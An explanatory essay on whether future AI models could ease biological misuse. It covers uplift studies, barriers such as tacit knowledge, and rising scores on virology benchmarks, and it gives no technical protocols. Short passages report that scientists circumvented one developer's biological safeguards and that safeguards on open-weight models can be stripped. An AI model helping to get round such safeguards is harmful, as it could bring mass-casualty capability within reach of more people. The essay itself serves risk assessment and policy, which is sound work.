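# Biological misuse and future AI models: how fast the capability is growing and why to plan before it arrives

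## What does it mean for an AI model to help with biological misuse?

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of biology to cause harm, above all by making or releasing a dangerous agent. It does not include laboratory accidents, which belong to the neighbouring field of biosafety. General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are relevant because they can explain biological research, draft laboratory protocols and help a user work out why an experiment failed. Hazardous biological knowledge is information or skill that would materially help someone cause mass biological harm. The central claim about these models is that successive generations will make such knowledge much easier to use, and so put it within reach of more people, and that governments and companies should prepare protective measures before this happens because those measures take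 a long time to build.

### Uplift

An AI model that answers hard questions about viruses adds to the danger only if someone does better with it than they would have with other resources, such as the internet. Researchers call the size of this improvement "uplift."

Bicycle repair can illustrate how uplift is measured. Twenty people who have never repaired a gear hub each get a broken one and an afternoon to fix it. Ten may use the internet, and the other ten may use the internet and an AI model. If three people succeed with the internet alone and seven succeed with the model, the uplift is 40 percentage points, or a little over twofold. A large relative uplift can still be small in absolute terms. A rise from one success in a thousand attempts to four is a fourfold uplift, but it is only 0.3 percentage points, and 996 attempts still fail. Even a very knowledgeable model may give no uplift,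 either because the repair manual was already online and easy to follow or because everyone failed for lack of the right spanner.

Early warnings about AI and biology often didn't compare the models with the internet alone. In his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI, Titus (2023) described asking teams that tested language models for this danger how much of the models' information was already on the internet. To his knowledge, nobody had yet checked. Researchers now run controlled trials to make this comparison. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet. The internet-only group had to avoid even the AI summaries that search engines place above their results.

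Choosing a baseline to compare a new model with is harder than it looks. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the trade-off. If testers compare each new model with whatever people can already use, the baseline rises every year, and each model can appear to add little even while the public's total capability keeps growing. Some developers therefore compare new models with the resources available in a fixed past year, which keeps the baseline constant but may make it less realistic over time.

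*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how organisations differ in what they mean by "uplift". RAND, a research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK government's AI institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it to mean a change in performance between versions of a model, with no person in the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting with an explicit risk model, in effect a statement of who is attempting what, and basing the definition of uplift on it.

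### Why so few people could cause mass harm

Before general-purpose AI, a person who wanted to cause biological harm on a mass scale needed intent, knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and time all at once. Sandbrink observed in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that very few people have the intent. The knowledge is scattered across specialist literature, and a beginner does not know which questions to ask. Equipment costs money, regulators control some of the materials, and the work takes so long that funds, patience or luck may run out. Secrecy makes all of this harder. Sandbrink notes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited even the Soviet and Iraqi state programmes.

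Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, even though its lead scientist was a virologist with a doctorate and had relevant protocols. Sandbrink attributes the failure partly to gaps in the scientist's understanding and partly to trouble with the lab work, but acknowledges that other causes contributed.

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Sandbrink distinguishes several kinds because an AI model affects them differently. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as skill with a pipette, and a chatbot can do little to teach it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a protocol that experienced workers know but do not publish. People can put these into words, so a model may be able to supply them. "Communal" tacit knowledge emerges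 when specialists from several fields pool what they know, and a model that draws on all those fields might stand in for part of the group.

Biologists also distinguish wet-lab work, in which they handle biological material, from in silico work, which happens only on a computer. A DNA sequence designed in silico is not yet a molecule, let alone an organism, so even a good design does not remove the wet-lab barriers. Somebody must still synthesise the sequence and test whether it does what the software predicted, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, points out. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) likewise concludes that AI-enabled design does not replace experimental validation.

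The barriers multiply, since a person who passes four of them and fails at the fifth causes no mass harm. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a mathematical model of such a chain to ask whether the many weakly resourced actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater danger. Invented numbers show how a chain of this kind behaves. Give a weak actor a one-in-ten chance at each of five steps and a strong actor a nine-in-ten chance:

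- The weak actor completes the chain with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 attempts. The strong actor completes it with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 times in 100.
- If 10,000 weak actors and one strong actor each try once, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for all the weak actors together and 0.59 for the strong one. The strong actor is the likelier culprit.
- Remove two of the five steps. The weak actors' expected successes rise a hundredfold, to 10, and the strong actor's rise only to 0.73.

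In the more realistic published model, an actor's chance of passing a step rises along an S-shaped curve as the actor's power grows, and a few actors hold most of the power. The reversal still occurs. According to *Who Should We Fear More*, the expected perpetrator is a highly powered actor when many steps are necessary, but quickly becomes a low-powered one as the number of steps falls. The model treats the steps as independent, which is a strong assumption for AI because the same assistant might make several steps easier at once.

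### Novices, experts and two kinds of AI system

Novice uplift is help that lets people with little training do what was already possible, which increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Expert uplift is help that lets trained teams do more or work faster, which could make an attack worse or bring it sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that specialists still disagree about which effect dominates.

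Real users do not fit neatly into these groups. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists in the field would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state programme is already so capable that its relative gain may be small, but Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter more there in absolute terms, because the programme has the staff and laboratories to act on it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* similarly argues that the same piece of information can be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or tacit knowledge to use it.

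How an AI system could help also depends on what kind of system it is. Large language models learn mostly from text, and people use them through conversation. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and help users design new proteins or other biological agents. Sandbrink, who introduced the term "biological design tool", argued that language models would mainly give more people access to existing capabilities, whereas design tools would increase the maximum harm that sophisticated actors could do. He also thought the combination needed watching, because a language model that operates design tools for users could make that greater harm possible for many more people.

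Some of that convergence has already happened. Developers are building chat interfaces into biological design software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although little research measures how much this helps novices. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, a general-purpose model, designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) that laboratory experiments then validated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. The claim about successor models is mainly about general-purpose systems, and it applies to design tools chiefly where a language model enables someone to use them who otherwise couldn't.

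Most of the knowledge at stake is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. Medical researchers, for example, routinely need to troubleshoot failed cell cultures. Chan and colleagues recall that during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Someone who wanted to cause harm might want similar predictions. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem simply by removing biology from their models. Titus asked senators to consider the harm from overreaction as well, including the deaths of patients because restrictions had held back the development of a drug.

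### What a model can do and what a user can get

Developers of the most advanced models try to manage the risk of biological misuse with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by the developer, that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold would limit the probability or severity of harm, which is what people care about, but nobody can estimate it reliably. A compute threshold would be based on the processing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what the model can do in biology. A capability threshold is a compromise between the two.

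The forum found that companies' published frameworks use different wording but much the same core test, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. There is no agreed measure of "significantly", so each developer has to use its own judgement. Crossing the threshold does not show that an attack has become feasible. The forum cautions that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and materials, and it treats the threshold mainly as a prompt for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

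A user may get much less help from a model than it is able to give, because of its safeguards. These include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (separate programs that check questions and answers for dangerous content), monitoring of how people use the model, and limits on who gets access. Testers therefore measure ability and protection separately. The Frontier Model Forum explains that many biosafety evaluations take place before the developer adds safeguards, so that the results reflect the model's underlying ability. Safeguard evaluations take place afterwards and show what dangerous content still gets through. A model can therefore score very highly on a virology test but refuse to answer the same questions from a member of the public.

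In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025 and earlier, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work despite the models' safeguards. These are self-reports from people answering test questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the same safeguards would work against someone seeking help with a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had circumvented its biological safeguards, including controls meant to keep out users from certain regions. That case involved real research, and the company did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

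An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safeguards themselves, which can eliminate the difference between what the model is able to do and what users can get it to do.

### Who studies the question

Developers do much of the testing, since they have a new model before anyone else and can examine it without its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish results in documents released with their models, usually called system cards or model cards. Companies also try to agree on common evaluations, thresholds and accounts of the threat through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*.

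Some governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines both biological ability and the strength of safeguards, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats them separately. AISI's biology tests cover protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting as well as questions and answers, because AISI considers knowledge alone far less useful than the support a trained researcher can give. SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, builds biology tests for AI models and worked with the company Scale AI on the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Academic biologists and public-health researchers also work on the problem. For example, the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University studies how to govern a narrow set of high-consequence risks while keeping the benefits of AI for medicine. Forecasters ask specialists and people with a good record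 of prediction to estimate the dates and probabilities of future capabilities and harms.

A direct experiment on whether AI helps people make a biological weapon could break national law or an arms-control treaty, and publishing it could spread hazardous knowledge. Researchers therefore often use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls benign proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Outsiders cannot always tell how good these substitutes are. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, finds many evaluations too opaque to judge. It also argues that they fail to capture the physical bottlenecks that the most sceptical experts base their case on, though Epoch AI is unsure how strong that case is.

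## Why would more capable models make hazardous knowledge easier to use?

The argument that better models will make hazardous biology easier took its present form in the summer of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two papers and testimony to the US Senate presented versions of it, some claiming much more than others.

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four non-scientists had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named pathogens that scientists already regard as pandemic threats and directed the groups to published methods and commercial suppliers. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible,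 even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

An hour-long classroom exercise cannot support such a strong conclusion. The paper describes the exercise as qualitative, with no pre-registration, no repeated prompts and no detailed records. Nobody did any laboratory work. The participants had already heard experts discuss biological risk, and they could use search engines. Sandbrink pointed out that no control group attempted the same task with the internet alone, so the exercise cannot show what the chatbots added. The chatbots also overlooked an essential requirement of one approach they described. Soice and colleagues accept that the chatbots of 2023 could not reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process, but they attribute this more to gaps in public knowledge about which agents would cause a pandemic than to the limits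 of the models.

Sandbrink, writing in the same month, was more cautious. He called the risks still largely speculative and left open whether the models of the time were any better than a search engine for learning about dual-use topics. He also described how later models might be better.

In July the chief executive of Anthropic gave the argument a timetable. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported on six months of tests that his company had run with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm, he wrote, involve knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but only "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models without guardrails would fill in all of them. (In January 2026 he described models as probably approaching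 that point, for users with a degree in some science or engineering subject other than biology.)

Amodei based the extrapolation on the inputs to AI development. He roughly measured a system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one or two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year, for total growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. The extrapolation is weakest in linking this growth to biology. A twentyfold increase in inputs may not produce a twentyfold increase in skill at a particular laboratory problem, and the testimony does not show how the two are related. Amodei also described the biology findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders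 could not check the findings.

### The argument in steps

Together, these early statements amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Causing mass harm with biology takes specialised knowledge, and the difficulty of getting it stops many people who might otherwise try.
2. A language model can supply some of that knowledge in a form that a non-specialist can act on.
3. Later models will supply more of it, because the abilities that make a model useful in biology also make it useful for harm.
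4. This help will eventually reach the steps at which most people now fail.
5. The other barriers, chiefly hands-on skill, materials and intent, will not stop everyone who gets that far.

If all five premises hold, each generation of models enlarges the group of people who could cause mass harm, unless safeguards prevent it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that determining whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound theoretical account of how it would do so and a robust method of testing that account. The five premises are such an account, but however plausible they are, only experiments can show how large the effect is.

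The first premise has some direct support. In the spoken version of his testimony, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Amodei said the need for specialised expertise is part of what currently keeps the public safe from attacks. Aum Shinrikyo's failure, despite its money and its trained virologist, also supports the premise. But expertise includes both knowledge that people can look up and hands-on skill, and most of the disagreement about the remaining premises is over how much of it is each.

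### From public information to usable help

In 2023, sceptics argued that models added nothing because the necessary information was already on the internet. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei answers that this was never true, because search engines could not supply certain key steps or much of the practical know-how. He says that models were clearly going beyond Google for some steps by the end of 2023, but gives no figures. His claim is slightly puzzling because language models learn mostly from published text. A plausible explanation is that a model can combine fragments from many documents into an answer that no single document contains.

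The argument does not depend on this, however. It holds if a model can help people use public knowledge that most of them cannot use unaided. A model might do so in several ways.

The simplest reason is that models can gather scattered knowledge. Sandbrink observed that a language model can draw many sources together, explain them at the user's level and point out variables the user did not know to ask about. This last ability matters most for novices, who can't search for variables they don't know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, although the information is already online, general-purpose AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone.

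A model can also tailor its help to the user's situation and keep adjusting it when the work goes wrong. In the 2026 essay, Amodei worries more about this extended help than about any fixed piece of knowledge. He compares it to an expert in technical support guiding a non-technical person through fixing a computer, except that the help would probably last for weeks or months. Someone whose experiment has failed needs to know why, and a written protocol may not explain it because the answer depends on what that person did.

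Besides answering technical questions, someone running a long project has to break the work into tasks, put them in order and revise the plan when a task fails or a supply runs out. Developers now build "agents", models that can plan, remember earlier work, use software and carry out many steps with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief, suggests that agents could reduce the practical burden of a harmful project by coordinating its tasks, even where the underlying science remains just as hard. Sandbrink had already argued that if individuals and small groups can do scientific work that once took a large team, they no longer have to keep a large team secret.

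Finally, an agent can operate specialised software for someone who could not do so themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a user of advanced biological tools often has to choose the right tool, type commands, prepare the input data, write short programs, interpret technical output and link several tools together. Each of these tasks used to exclude people without training in both biology and computing. There are also many more tools than before. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

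*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools. This is well short of designing something dangerous with them, and the study recommends testing design ability separately. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review of the field by a non-profit security organisation, judged that coding agents had matured in ways that lower the barriers to computational biology. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI to be able to coordinate several advanced tools across a whole project soon, but does not treat this as a current ability. It also stresses that AI can lower these barriers without advancing biological science.

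### Why harmful skill comes with useful skill

A model can get better at helping with weapons even if its developer doesn't intend it to. For example, a medical researcher with a failed cell culture needs help interpreting the results, listing and ranking the possible causes, and choosing a test to distinguish between them. Those skills are the same whatever the culture is for. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that its own models' abilities to reason over biological data, predict chemical reactions and guide experiments could speed up medicine, but could also help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats.

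Medical demand also pushes developers towards these abilities. Pannu (2025) told the US House of Representatives that models would have to move from simple recall towards complex reasoning to help more with biomedical research, and that reasoning models had improved significantly over the previous two years. People could already look up biological facts in a library, but they used to need an expert to reason about an unfamiliar problem, whether their purpose was good or bad.

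Researchers disagree about how tightly the useful and harmful abilities are joined. Soice and colleagues thought developers could largely separate them by leaving certain publications out of the training data. By their preliminary estimate, removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk, though the resulting models would contribute less to fields such as virology. They reasoned that a model cannot disclose or reason with information it lacks. This is surely right about a specific fact, but a model that reasons well may be able to work out part of what is missing. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that later modification may partly restore abilities that developers filtered out. Filtering may therefore delay the harmful skill without permanently separating it from the useful one.

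Greater general ability does not improve every skill at the same rate. Better reasoning, planning and coding help where the difficulty is intellectual. They help less where a person has to handle living material, or in stages of weapon-making that ordinary researchers never practise and seldom describe. The fastest gains are therefore likely to be in work done on a computer.

### Why progress can look harmless

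If models improve quickly at some steps and slowly at others, their effect on the whole project can stay small for a long time. As an invented example, suppose a project has four stages, all of which must succeed. A person without a model has a chance of 0.5 at each of the first two, 0.2 at the third and 0.1 at the fourth. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the project is the product of these four numbers.

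| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| A model perfects the first two stages | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| A later model also improves the last two | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first model does almost as well as possible at the stages it helps with, but 98 attempts in 100 still fail. The later model raises the chance of success fifteenfold. A test that covered only the first two stages would not predict this increase, because the first model already had a perfect score on it. The forecast should therefore be based on how well models do at the stages where people still fail, which tend to be the hardest to test.

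Real projects differ from this example partly because their stages are correlated. A person who is good at one stage is likely to be good at the others. In the extreme case, the one person in ten who can pass the last stage can also pass the first three. The group's chance of success is then 0.1, twenty times the product in the table. Perfecting the first two stages would add nothing, because the people who can pass the last stage did not need help with the earlier ones. Raising the chances of passing the last two stages to 0.6 and 0.5 would raise the group's chance to 0.5. Correlation therefore makes the starting risk higher than the simple product suggests, and makes the last bottleneck matter even more.

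People can also try again. If one attempt at the last stage has a 0.1 chance of success, five independent attempts have about a 0.41 chance of producing at least one success. This raises the whole project's chance to about 0.02, the same as if a model had perfected the first two stages. But attempts are seldom independent, because someone who does not know why an experiment failed will probably repeat the mistake, using up time and materials. Troubleshooting help may therefore be worth more than its effect on a single attempt suggests. Recruiting someone with the missing skill can also remove a bottleneck without any help from AI, but the recruit might reveal the project to others.

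Slow growth in overall risk is only weak evidence that models will not get past the hardest stages, but none of this shows that they will.

### Skill that nobody writes down

Sceptics have a stronger argument in tacit knowledge than in the fact that much of the information is already public, because a model cannot convey in text what nobody can put into words. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues from the history of weapons programmes that written instructions have never been enough. A Soviet institute designed two biological weapons and sent extensive protocols and samples to the facilities that were to produce them, but the staff there could not make the weapons without the designers' help. At one plant, production took five years. The designers had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the protocol to the site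 then took three more years of experiments. If professionals with samples, a factory and state backing could not work from the documents, a novice with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed.

Ouagrham-Gormley adds that a user without basic training cannot tell good advice from bad. She reports that recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice. Sandbrink expected such errors to disappear as developers improved their models. But Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that even with perfect instructions, the user would still lack laboratory skill and the expertise to adapt them to local conditions.

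She also thinks most assessments stop too early. Designing or obtaining an agent is only the first part of making a weapon, and later stages call for different expertise and expose the agent to contamination and other damage. What happens at one stage can ruin the next. On this account, the table above makes the attacker's task look too easy, because it treats success as four separate hurdles and leaves out the work of fitting the stages together. The warnings also have a poor record. She notes that since the 1980s, people have claimed that one technology after another would let untrained people make biological weapons.

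Ouagrham-Gormley's account conflicts directly with Sandbrink's view that a model might replace some of a team's communal knowledge. She argues that a team creates this knowledge by working together, that no member has all of it, and that it tends to disappear when the team splits up. If she is right, it never enters the published record, so a model trained on that record cannot learn it. They may both be right about different things, since some of what specialists give each other is just information from another field, which a model can provide.

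Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that tacit knowledge matters less than sceptics claim. They examined a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses. They derived from these a set of elements that make technical projects succeed, all of which a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and concluded that these could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

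The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Conversations show what a model can explain, but not whether a novice could carry it out. The comparison with chemistry is also doubtful. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination seldom matters in chemistry, while in biology a stray organism multiplies and can take over a culture within hours. A novice might not understand the failure for weeks, if ever. Still, Brent and McKelvey make it hard to argue that unwritten skill blocks every amateur from every complex project. One reader who reports having worked with DNA also objected that Olvera exaggerated how much expert technique most of the work requires.

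The Soviet case can support either side. What was missing was contact with people who understood the process and could respond when something went wrong. A model that converses with its user comes closer to providing this than any manual does, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that newer systems can give real-time advice over video and audio. But the Soviet designers were there in person, working with the equipment themselves, and adaptation still took years.

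Olvera considers tacit knowledge a real barrier today but does not expect it to last. Engineers can build some of an expert's judgement into automated equipment, although experts still need to calibrate it for each new procedure. Even the most sceptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. The tacit-knowledge objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a chatbot alone can turn a novice into a virologist, and weaker as a forecast about later systems. Laboratory trials are needed to measure how much models already help at the bench.

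### Materials and intent

OpenAI acknowledges that physical access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one, and that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about the route to a weapon. The Belfer Center at Harvard University sees the danger in the combination of advanced models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, which together can turn a digital design into a physical product. On that view, controls on materials can do much to limit the risk, however good the models become. Amodei supports compulsory checks on synthetic DNA orders as a complement to safeguards on models, and noted in January 2026 that US federal law did not require them.

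Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass death have tended not to occur in the same person. Somebody able to release a plague has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose, while the people most likely to want mass death usually lack the discipline to acquire the skill. A model that supplied the skill would give these people the ability they lack. As a hypothetical example, if one person in a million has the motive, 10,000 people have the ability, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If ten million people have the ability, the expected number is ten. If motive is rarer among today's experts than in the general population, the starting figure is below 0.01 and the increase is even steeper.

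Someone with both the motive and the ability to attack may still not act. Amodei calls this the best objection to his position, though he has rarely seen it raised. An attacker might fear infection, prefer a weapon that can be aimed at particular people, or lack the patience for months of work even with a model's guidance. Amodei replies that motives change, that some terrorists do put great time and effort into attacks, and that a single case would be enough. He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, and thinks the serious risk builds up over a few years and across millions of people.

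That reply shows why rare intent is poor protection against a very large harm. It gives no estimate of the probability, and no test of a model's biological ability can provide one. A model might also affect how many people try. Sandbrink suggested that if AI assistants made laboratory work look more achievable, more groups and individuals would attempt it, increasing the chance that one succeeded.

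## How fast are models improving on biology tests?

Scores on tests of practical biology have risen from one generation of models to the next, as expected if each generation makes hazardous knowledge easier to use. The best models now outscore specialists on questions from the specialists' own fields. The speed of the rise is harder to establish, because testers do not always use the same questions, settings or scoring rules. Higher scores do not by themselves show that models help people more in the laboratory.

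### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. Its 322 questions are about practical work in virology laboratories, especially experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio explains that they cover dual-use methods but leave out overtly hazardous material. Virologists who have a PhD or are studying for one wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that a model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one.

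This rule makes guessing nearly useless, since four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024. It also turns small improvements in judgement into large gains in score. Suppose a question has seven statements and errors on them are independent. Someone who judges 81% of statements correctly will get about 23% of such questions right. At 89% the score is 44%, and at 92.5% it is 58%.

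The 36 virologists who took the test could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had already matched the median virologist, as Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reported. Later OpenAI models did much better:

| Date | Model | Score on the full VCT | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
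| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | Ahead of 94% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | Ahead of all |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | Ahead of all |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | Above the GPT-5.5 score |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and is for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent.

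Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) goes further back, covering 27 models released over about three years. The top score on the VCT rose more than fourfold in that time. But Justen used only the questions without images, so those scores are not directly comparable with the ones in the table.

The best score in the table rose by 8.2 points in the year to April 2026 and by another 5.8 points in the next five months. The later gain is equivalent to about 14 points a year, but it is thin evidence of an acceleration because Astra's score varies with who runs the test and how they count refusals. When OpenAI ran the same test on Astra, the score was 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right. If refusals earned nothing in the first calculation, Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those questions out, as SecureBio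 does, would give about 60.2%, compared with the 57.8% that SecureBio measured. These four scores are all defensible, and they span 7.3 points, almost as much as the gain from o3 to GPT-5.5.

SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score a margin of error of only 0.3 points either way, which probably reflects variation between repeated runs on the same questions. A new set of 322 equally difficult questions could easily shift the score by two or three points.

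The most recent assessment does not suggest an acceleration either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" from earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological capability.

### When a model refuses to answer

A newer model can score lower than an older one just because it refuses more questions. Suppose the newer model refuses 35% of the questions on a test and gets 60% of the rest right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 39% and looks worse than an older model that answers every question and gets half of them right. The newer model's score is 60% if refusals are excluded and 74% if they count as correct.

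On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concerns viruses that experts consider especially worrying, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90%, and GPT-5.5 refused almost none. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 both scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered, but Opus 4's lead means little because the few questions it answered may have been unusually easy.

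Counting refusals as successes can make a model seem to have improved more than it has. On a 60-question test of tacit knowledge that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, Astra answered 38 questions correctly (63.3%) and refused or evaded 16 others. Counting those 16 as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as an upper bound, and attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training. The cleanest comparison between two models uses "helpful-only" versions of both, which developers have not trained to refuse.

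Refusals can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts, measures whether models refuse hazardous questions and answer harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless prompts one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A tester who reruns an old model as a baseline might therefore get a different score from the one at launch, even though the model is no more capable at biology.

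### Combining tests into one index

SecureBio reports its results on a public dashboard that covers more than three years, nine developers and over a dozen measures. It runs each test with identical settings, which removes some of the problems above. The dashboard also gives each model a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index (BCI), which SecureBio calculates with the same method as Epoch AI's general Epoch Capabilities Index.

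That method gives each model a capability, *C*, and each test a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the observed scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to link them.

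On an invented test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 should score about 73%, 88% and 95%. Each additional ten index points raises the score by less than the previous ten, because fewer questions remain to be solved. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so a model at 160 is not "7% more capable" than one at 150.

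SecureBio reports that the best models have passed the human-expert baselines and that biological capabilities continue to rise, but its announcement of the index gives no rate of growth. An index can also hide disagreement between the tests it combines. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the VCT score rose by about four points, while the human-pathogen score was nearly unchanged, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. The score on World Class Bio, which tests knowledge only a handful of specialists have, fell from 67.6% to 61.6%.

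Some of this change may come from differences between versions of a model. SecureBio scored a pre-release GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on World Class Bio in April 2026. In June, it described GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% as about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that the older model scored about 59%. The gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore about nine or fifteen points, depending on which version of GPT-5.5 is the baseline.

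### When a test runs out of room

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its practical maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In June 2025, Epoch AI examined the three public tests that appeared most often in developers' assessments of biological risk. Two had largely saturated: LAB-Bench, which covers general laboratory research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions on hazardous knowledge resemble a science quiz. The third, the VCT, had not. On most of the public multiple-choice tests that Epoch AI charted, models had gone from scoring below experts in early 2023 to scoring well above them.

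A multiple-choice test can saturate earlier than an open-ended test of the same material. In one part of LAB-Bench, the test-makers put an error into a published protocol, and the model chooses the correction from a list. Models seemed to have nearly saturated this part, but the questions became difficult again when OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so that the model had to write the answer itself. Astra scored 41.4% on the open-ended version, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes. Both scores are below 54%, the 80th percentile for PhD scientists.

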